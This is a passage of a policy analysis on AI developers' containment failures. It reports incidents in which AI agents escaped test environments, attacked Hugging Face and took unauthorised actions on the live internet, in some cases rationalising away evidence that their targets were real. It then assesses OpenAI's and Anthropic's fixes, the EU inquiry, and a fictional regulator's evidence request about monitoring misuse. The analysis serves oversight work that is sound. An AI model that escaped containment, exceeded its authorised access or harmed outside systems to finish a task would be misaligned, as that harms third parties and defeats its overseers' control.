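On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during government testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A regulator that tests models therefore needs containment as good as what it demands from developers.

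### What OpenAI changed

Both companies later published lists of corrective measures. In the tables below, "implemented" means the company says the measure is in place, "under way" means the company says it has started but not finished the work, and "promised" means the company says it is still planning or building the measure. "Tested" means the company has reported a result. A measure would count as independently checked only if outsiders had tested the correction itself.

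The statuses for OpenAI come from its technical report (OpenAI, 2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). They are as of August 26, except for one later test.

| OpenAI's measure | Status | What a regulator could ask for next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the internal model that led the attack out of use and encrypt it | Implemented | Records of access since July |
| Delay training runs for its most advanced models | Implemented | The conditions for restarting them |
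| Bar high-risk work from direct or indirect internet access | Implemented | Results of outsiders' attempts to get out |
| Run high-risk model code in isolated virtual machines with two layers of network protection | Implemented | The same attempts with one layer switched off |
| Restrict outside connections across research systems | Under way | A list of connections still open |
| Isolate or replace shared services that agents can reach | Under way | A list of those services |
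| Add sensors and alerts across research systems | Under way | Detection rates for planted intrusions |
| Monitor models' reasoning and actions during training and tests | Under way; tested on this incident | The share of work covered, and results on other incidents |
| Alert staff day and night, and pause the activity unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes | Implemented | Times of real alerts and pauses |
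| Regularly attack its own research systems with AI | Under way | Weaknesses found and repair dates |
| Build a tool to halt evaluations across the company | Promised | A timed drill |
| Stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert | Promised | A timed drill |
| Set rules for escalating misbehaviour and deciding who can stop work | Promised | Decisions made under the rules |
| Strengthen training against misaligned behaviour | Under way; later tested on Astra | Results on tests that OpenAI didn't design |

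None of these measures counts as independently checked. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings and identify improvements, but OpenAI doesn't report that CrowdStrike tested the new controls. METR's investigation covered neither the planned repairs nor the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviewed the repairs, as did a board committee. The committee is more independent of management, but OpenAI published no results from the committee's review.

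OpenAI lists many of the measures under the heading "Changes made", including some that it was still developing. A reader who read only the headings would think the work was further along than it was. A regulator should record the status of each measure separately, as bank supervisors do with a corrective plan.

The best evidence that a control works is for the monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI states that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is a useful test on real records, but OpenAI also says that, during its investigation, it used hindsight to make the monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour in this incident. The system may therefore do worse on the next incident, especially if agents misbehave in a new way. A better test would use incidents that the people tuning the monitor hadn't seen.

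Staff can also let a run continue after an alert, as OpenAI's did in June. The new 30-minute rule directly addresses that mistake by requiring staff to pause unless they can conclusively rule out a problem. Only the records of later alerts can show whether staff comply when a pause would delay an important model.

Astra behaved far better in OpenAI's honeypot test than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. This is some evidence that OpenAI's training has improved, but the test doesn't show whether the new barriers would contain a model that did attack.

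Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. A prompt can be a control if it specifies which systems are off limits. Without seeing this one, outsiders can't tell whether the agents ignored a clear boundary or never received one. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises before the incident, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198. A regulator could ask which of the 198 are still in use and whether anyone has shown that they can be solved.

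### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the situation as of August 31. The table's entry on the transcript search includes the work Anthropic reported in September.

| Anthropic's measure | Status | What a regulator could ask for next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block escape attempts and unexpected internet access during tests, using a real-time classifier | Implemented | Detection rates on planted attempts |
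| Move high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation | Implemented; further attacks on it under way | What those attacks found |
| Correct faulty settings found in internal test environments | Under way | A dated list of faults and repairs |
| Use a similar classifier in riskier training environments | Under way; some remained paused | Which environments run without the latest version |
| Review records of most other internal agent use afterwards | Implemented | The share of use covered |
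| Prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections | Promised | Attempts to do so, and what happened |
| Make it harder for reviewers to dismiss flagged training environments | Under way | A sample of dismissed flags |
| Have outside testers follow new rules on isolation and monitoring | Implemented | An inspection of a tester's systems |
| Search past transcripts for further incidents | Implemented; tested against the four known cases | Results on planted cases |
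| Get an independent review from METR | Promised | Its scope, and whether it covers the repairs |

The new rules for outside testers address the cause of the Irregular incidents quite directly. Under the rules, testers should run hacking exercises without internet access by default and check the set-up before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each exercise can be solved, and tell the model explicitly what it mustn't touch. During the test, a monitor should watch the model and end the run if the model goes out of bounds.

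Anthropic says it has resumed outside hacking tests under these rules. But the original fault arose because Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about a set-up that Anthropic thought was closed. A tester's promise to follow the rules could fail in the same way, so somebody should inspect the systems.

Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it blamed operational security and two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to solve a narrow task. The revision is a good sign, because a company that blamed only an open connection might have closed it and stopped there, much as TD Bank blamed its software and overlooked its budget.

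Anthropic's earlier security work was a serious effort that still had a gap. In April it began a company-wide push and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The exit criteria could show that each team had finished its assigned work, but not that the assignments covered everything needed.

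Human reviewers were another weak point. In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and reinstated those only after repairs. But it found that reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with the June alert. At both companies, a regulator would learn more from a sample of dismissed alerts than from another measurement of the detector.

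Both companies said the safeguards on their released products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. That may be true, but they had deliberately turned those safeguards off. Turning them off is often the only way to find out what a model can do, so the barriers around the test have to work without them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also both resumed testing on their own authority. OpenAI restarted in July, one day after a repair that soon failed. Anthropic restarted with more protections, but before METR's planned review. The duties that Kodama and Chen describe do not require a developer to get a regulator's approval before restarting a dangerous test. TD Bank, by contrast, needs written clearance from the OCC before changing a deadline in its plan.

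### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The EU was the first to use its new powers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that, by Euronews' account, the AI Office judged those documents insufficient. The AI Office could then demand the rest.

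Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests in October without naming the companies. They covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments that they can't break out of. A good answer would need test results showing whether the barriers work, as well as a description of them.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that formal proceedings by the Commission could open that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was reading the replies, so the proceedings were likely but not certain.

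The main legal dispute is about when the AI Act applies. Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover either set of incidents, because both happened during testing. Their argument is strongest for the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

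The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. There is a reasonable argument for that view, since a company with models on the European market has to assess and reduce their risks, and those risks don't disappear when its staff test one of the models. The exemption also covers only research before a model goes on the market, so it may matter when GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 first became available in the EU and when each test took place. The Commission could establish those dates from company records before it argues about what the exemption means.

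A broad reading of the exemption would leave a large gap, because the most dangerous tests often use the newest models with their safeguards off. But if a narrow reading applied the full set of legal duties to every test of an unfinished model, companies might run fewer tests, including those that reveal dangerous abilities before release. The Commission could reduce this risk by focusing on containment, since a developer can measure a model's hacking ability without giving the model a route to other people's computers.

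California's law already covers part of this. It applies to developers that have begun training a sufficiently large model, even if they haven't released it. The largest developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state would hear about risks from models that are never sold. But each summary covers only what the developer chose to assess, and developers can miss things. Anthropic's spring security work, for example, had overlooked outside evaluations.

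## A worked evidence request for one control

A regulator that can demand internal records still has to decide which ones to ask for. This example is fictional, including every number about the company. A developer called Tarn sells access to a model that is good at finding security holes. On January 12, police told Tarn that a criminal gang had spent five months using the model to break into hospital networks. The gang had spread its work over 14 accounts, and Tarn's monitoring, which flags suspicious accounts for analysts to close, missed all of them. Tarn publicly admitted the failure and promised better monitoring. In February, the regulator sent Tarn a list of the evidence it wanted by October 20.

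The case is plausible. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026.

### What official forms leave out

Official incident forms would give the regulator a start, but they mostly cover what went wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the European Commission's template for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must report the root cause, their response, any safeguards that failed or that users got around, and any patterns that seem connected to the incident, such as near misses. None of the template's nine items requires a test of whether the correction worked. In the Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems, *Reporting Template* (2025), a company ticks "yes" or "no" for whether its risk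 assessment is still adequate. California's form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, comes closer. It advises developers to validate their monitors, work with independent auditors, and verify containment before restarting AI agents after an incident. The practices are voluntary and concern agents that act without instructions, so Tarn's regulator would have to adapt them to people who misuse a model. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the White House was still designing a process for developers to report incidents.

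### Choosing the measure in advance

The regulator needs a measure of success that Tarn can't choose after seeing the results. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting two kinds of indicator in pairs. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on hacking exercises. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator has to meet its own threshold. If the developer can't meet it, development stops until the controls are good enough.

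One of their suggested control indicators is the number of jailbroken interactions per month. That would be a poor choice here, because the number would also fall if Tarn's monitoring got worse.

The regulator therefore plants a known number of attackers. Tarn's model can solve more than half of a set of expert hacking exercises, so Tarn's monitoring must stop at least 80% of the planted attackers within 24 hours. An attacker counts as stopped only when Tarn has closed all of that attacker's accounts, because the gang succeeded by using many. Tarn could meet this target by closing every account that mentions security, so the regulator also plants harmless users, such as students and network defenders. Tarn may close the accounts of no more than 5% of these users.

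### The request

Most of the eight items come from AML supervision, and the rest from safety cases.

| The regulator asks for | What would satisfy it | What would not | Borrowed from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The root cause and a named owner | A cause that Tarn can correct, with supporting records, and an executive with the power to delay a launch | "Attackers are becoming more sophisticated", or a committee as owner | AML for the cause, safety cases for the owner |
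| 2. Dated records of the change, with staff and budget | Deployment logs, and staffing and spending before and after | An approved plan or a budget request | AML |
| 3. The share of traffic covered | Figures for every route to the model, including cloud resellers and internal use, checked against billing and server records | The share of accounts covered, or a list from the monitoring team alone | AML |
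| 4. Alerts followed from detection to action | Complete files on 200 alerts that the regulator picks at random | Total alerts or bans, or cases that Tarn picks | AML |
| 5. Test accounts run by an outsider | Results for planted users whom Tarn's analysts can't recognise | A test that Tarn runs itself or knows the date of | AML and safety cases |
| 6. A lookback over earlier logs | The new monitoring run over a year of old conversations | A search for the 14 accounts Tarn already knows about | AML |
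| 7. Two quarters of sustained results | Item 5 repeated in both quarters, with some new attack techniques | One good month | AML |
| 8. Events that reopen the finding | Measurable events that reopen it automatically | A yearly review, or "material changes" as judged by management | Safety cases |

For the first item, the regulator also wants the name of someone who can challenge the owner. Campos and colleagues separate the managers who make decisions about a risk from the executive who runs the risk process and questions those decisions. If one person did both jobs at Tarn, they would be reviewing their own decision to launch a product without monitoring.

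The fifth item needs the most preparation. An outside security firm buys ordinary accounts through each route and writes scripts based on real attacks, some of which split the work among several accounts. It runs these scripts only against its own computers. One lawyer at Tarn knows about the test, but not which accounts are part of it. The firm records when Tarn closes each account and ends the attack after 24 hours, counting it as a miss if any account is still open. Tarn's engineers then run the recorded traffic through the old monitoring system while the firm watches. Comparing how the two systems handle the same attacks shows what the change achieved.

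### Tarn's reply

Tarn answers the first item by explaining that its old system scored each account separately, so it couldn't detect that several accounts were working on the same attack. Two analysts had proposed linking accounts a year before the police called, but a manager postponed the work because the engineers it needed were busy with a product launch. Tarn supplies the memo. It also names a vice president as the owner and a chief risk officer, who reports to the board, as the challenger.

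The deployment logs show that the new system, which links accounts by payment details and behaviour, went live on March 16. Tarn went from four analysts to ten and raised the monitoring budget from $1.5 million to $4 million a year. But four of the six new analysts have contracts that end in December, and Tarn hasn't decided whether to renew them.

The coverage figures reveal a larger problem.

| Route to the model | Share of requests | Share that Tarn monitors |
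| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarn's own app | 48% | 48% |
| Direct connections from customers' software | 30% | 30% |
| Cloud reseller A | 12% | 12% |
| Cloud reseller B | 6% | 0% |
| Staff and contractors | 4% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | 93% |

Tarn had publicly said it monitored 99.9% of accounts. That was true, because it counted each reseller as a single account, however many customers the reseller had. Reseller B doesn't pass on anything that would let Tarn tell the reseller's customers apart. It carries only 6% of the traffic, but police traced three of the gang's 14 accounts to it. Attackers can choose their route, so a large share of the attacks may come through a small, unmonitored share of the traffic.

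Tarn's monitoring created 2,000 alerts from April to September. The regulator examines 200 of them, and its experts judge 50 to be genuine attacks. Tarn closed the accounts within 24 hours in 47 of those cases, but four of the attackers returned under new names and kept working for over a month. Tarn therefore kept out 43 of the 50, or 86%. Among the 150 false alarms, it wrongly closed six accounts and restored five of them within two days.

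The outside firm planted 90 attackers on the monitored routes in the first of the two quarters. Tarn's system flagged 82 of them, and analysts stopped 77 of the 90 (86%) in time. The old system would have flagged only 31. This is the best evidence in the reply that Tarn changed something that matters. The firm also sent ten attackers through reseller B, and Tarn stopped none. Tarn closed the account of one of 40 harmless users.

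For the lookback, Tarn could search back only to August because it deletes conversations after six months. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice anticipated this difficulty. In the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that companies can't gather the relevant information only after an incident, because by then they may have lost or overwritten it. From August until the new system went live, the old one had caught 170 attackers. The new one finds 306 more in the logs. It also finds 45 of 50 examples that the outside firm hid there, so it probably misses about one in ten. The estimated number of attackers that the old system missed is therefore

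306 / 0.9 = 340,

and the old system caught about 170 of 510, or one-third. That is close to its result in the replay, 31 of 90. Tarn closes the accounts that are still open and gives police the 41 cases that seem to have real victims.

In the second quarter, the firm repeats 60 of its earlier attacks and adds 30 that use new techniques. For example, some attackers have an AI agent break the work into small coding tasks that look harmless.

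| | April to June | July to September, repeated attacks | July to September, new attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted attackers on monitored routes | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Stopped within 24 hours | 77 | 54 | 18 |
| Share stopped | 86% | 90% | 60% |

Tarn combines the last two columns, gets 72 of 90 and reports that it has met the 80% target exactly. But that combined rate depends on how many old attacks the firm repeated. The 95% interval for the new attacks runs from about 41% to 77%, entirely below the target. Tarn has got better at stopping the old attacks, but new ones often get through.

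For the last item, Tarn says it will reopen the finding if there is a new model, a new reseller, any change to the alert thresholds, or a result below 80% on the planted attackers. A new product will also reopen it "if management considers the change material". Stelling and colleagues found similar wording at important decision points in most developers' safety frameworks. At Tarn, this wording would let the managers who want to launch the product decide whether to reopen the finding.

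### The rating and the decision

The regulator adapts FATF's four grades for follow-up and rates each item as fully, largely, partly or not demonstrated. If it rates an item "not demonstrated", it also records whether it saw the control fail or received no evidence. The last column of the table shows the ratings Tarn would have received if it had supplied only its policy and training records.

| Item | Full reply | Policy and training records only |
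| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Root cause and owner | Fully | Partly |
| 2. Dated change, staff and budget | Largely | Partly |
| 3. Coverage | Partly | Not demonstrated: no evidence |
| 4. Alerts to action | Largely | Not demonstrated: no evidence |
| 5. Outsider's test accounts | Largely | Not demonstrated: no evidence |
| 6. Lookback | Largely | Not demonstrated: no evidence |
| 7. Two quarters of results | Partly | Not demonstrated: no evidence |
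| 8. Reopening events | Partly | Partly |

The regulator decided beforehand that coverage, action on alerts, the planted accounts and the sustained results must each reach at least "largely", because a serious weakness in any of them can let attackers through. It doesn't average the ratings because, on a scale of 0 to 3, Tarn would get 1.75, close to "largely", which would hide the problem at reseller B. Tarn falls short on two of these requirements, so the regulator finds that its monitoring works against known techniques on the monitored routes but isn't yet a demonstrated control.

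The regulator then sets three conditions. Within 60 days, Tarn must monitor reseller B's customers or stop serving its most capable model through B. Tarn must also extend monitoring to the internal use that is still unmonitored and delete the clause about management's judgement. Finally, it must stop 80% of attackers who use new techniques in another quarterly test. The regulator closes the items on the root cause and the lookback so that Tarn's staff can spend their time on what is still wrong.

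Under the rule proposed by Campos and colleagues, Tarn would have to halt all development work if it missed the threshold. Restricting one reseller is a more proportionate first step, because most of the monitoring works and the largest gap is on a route that Tarn can close. If Tarn missed the deadline, a wider restriction would be easier to justify.

### If Tarn sends only its policy and training records

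Suppose Tarn has the same monitoring but sends a different folder. It contains a revised misuse policy that names the responsible executive, the minutes of the board meeting that approved it, and records showing that all 340 employees in the relevant teams completed a course on cyber misuse, with an average score of 94% on the final quiz. In the policy, Tarn attributes the January failure to "evolving attacker techniques" and promises a review every year.

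The regulator can question the control's owner, and staff who have taken the course may recognise an attack sooner. But nothing in the folder concerns what the monitoring does, so the regulator can conclude only that Tarn has acknowledged the problem and designed a response. It wouldn't learn that Tarn now stops most planted attackers on the monitored routes but none who come through reseller B.

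A developer that had changed nothing could put together the same folder in a few weeks. It could model its policy on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer.

The regulator should ask again for the logs and tests, give a deadline, and count a refusal without a good reason against Tarn.

### Objections and replies

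The regulator wants specific records and tests, most of which only Tarn can supply. Tarn might object that it is being asked to prove its innocence, and a company that expects a long investigation after admitting a failure may decide not to admit the next one. But the request doesn't require Tarn to prove that nobody is misusing its model, which no developer can do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work in California's law. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims.

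The worry that such requests will discourage companies from admitting failures is more serious. A regulator can reduce it by sending the same request when it learns of a failure from the police or a journalist, so that companies gain nothing by staying silent. It can also give lower penalties to companies that report their own failures. Once Tarn has satisfied an item, the regulator should reopen it only if one of the listed events occurs.

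A small developer would find the full request expensive. Tarn paid the outside firm $600,000 for two quarters of tests, which a company with $20 million in revenue could hardly afford. The EU's Code allows smaller companies to comply in simpler ways, including exemptions from some reporting. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. A request designed for a few rich companies might then apply to many with less money.

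The regulator could start by using a smaller test. Suppose a small company's monitoring stops only a third of attackers, as Tarn's old system would have. The chance that it would stop at least 24 of 30 planted attackers, and so appear to meet the 80% target, is less than one in a million. A test with 30 attackers can therefore expose a very bad system, though it is too small to confirm that a system is just above the target. The change log, the coverage list and the name of the owner should also take little work to produce at a company with few products. But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A small company with a model as capable as Tarn's should still have to take the test, with help to cover the cost, perhaps by sharing a test with several other companies.

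(Account monitoring also has no counterpart for a model that anyone can download and run privately. For such a model, the regulator would have to ask about other controls, such as what the developer removed from the training data.)

Disclosure is a harder problem because the reply shows which route Tarn doesn't monitor and which techniques work, and both would help an attacker. The regulator should therefore publish the ratings, dates and overall results, but withhold the name of reseller B until Tarn has closed the gap. The outside firm should keep its scripts even from Tarn until each test ends, then share only what Tarn needs for repairs. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for audits, with redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

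Secure channels for this already exist or are under discussion. Companies can file reports confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, includes rules on protecting confidential information when the Commission evaluates a model. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. But each additional agency with a copy gives hackers another target, so the most sensitive files should stay on the developer's premises, where inspectors can read them.

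Fixed measures can also become outdated. An attacker who uses AI agents may soon finish in an hour what now takes a week, and a 24-hour target would then be far too slow. The EU's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out numerical performance indicators, tells readers not to expect them in the final version, and strengthens the reporting commitments instead. This avoids locking in a bad number, but makes it easier for companies to report at length without showing much.

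Tarn's regulator can keep measuring how many capable attackers the company stops in time while changing the test, as it did when it added 30 new attacks in the second quarter. The regulator should review the time limit every year and announce any change before the next test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures instead of only checking the company's. If Tarn can show by another method that it stops attackers equally well, the regulator should accept that evidence. The EU's Code likewise allows alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety.

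The objection about thresholds has only a partial answer. The 80% target is arbitrary, and nobody has agreed on a target for rare catastrophes. Suppose 1,000 attackers a year try to use Tarn's model, and society will accept a 1% yearly chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. The share of attackers Tarn must stop then depends almost entirely on a guess about how dangerous each attacker who gets through is.

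| Assumed chance that an attacker whom Tarn doesn't stop causes a catastrophe | Share of attackers Tarn must stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | None |

A test with 90 planted attackers can't show which row is right. Campos and colleagues also have trouble with the numbers. In their framework, the acceptable level of risk and the threshold for the danger together determine how strong the controls must be, but they admit that this relationship is still hard to quantify for AI. They point to aviation, where the US regulator, rather than the airlines or manufacturers, sets the limit at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

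AI has no equivalent limit. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers less than 25% for how well they define the risk they will accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the absence of risk thresholds among ten gaps in Britain's AI rules, and said decisions about which risks to accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Until governments make those decisions, a regulator can at least require each developer to publish the limit it uses and the reasons for it. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes something similar for the judgements behind safety claims, such as when to stop testing. Developers don't currently have to disclose these judgements as decisions.

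As with the uplift model for safety cases, uncertainty about the total danger matters less when the regulator is judging an improvement or looking for faults. Tarn's old system would have flagged about a third of the planted attackers, and its new one flags 91%. If the danger is great enough to require monitoring, leaving reseller B unmonitored is a fault whatever the target. The request is much less useful for deciding whether Tarn should sell such a capable model. If a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, even flagging 99% of attackers might not be enough, and the regulator would need evidence about other controls, such as limits on who can use the model and what it will do for them.
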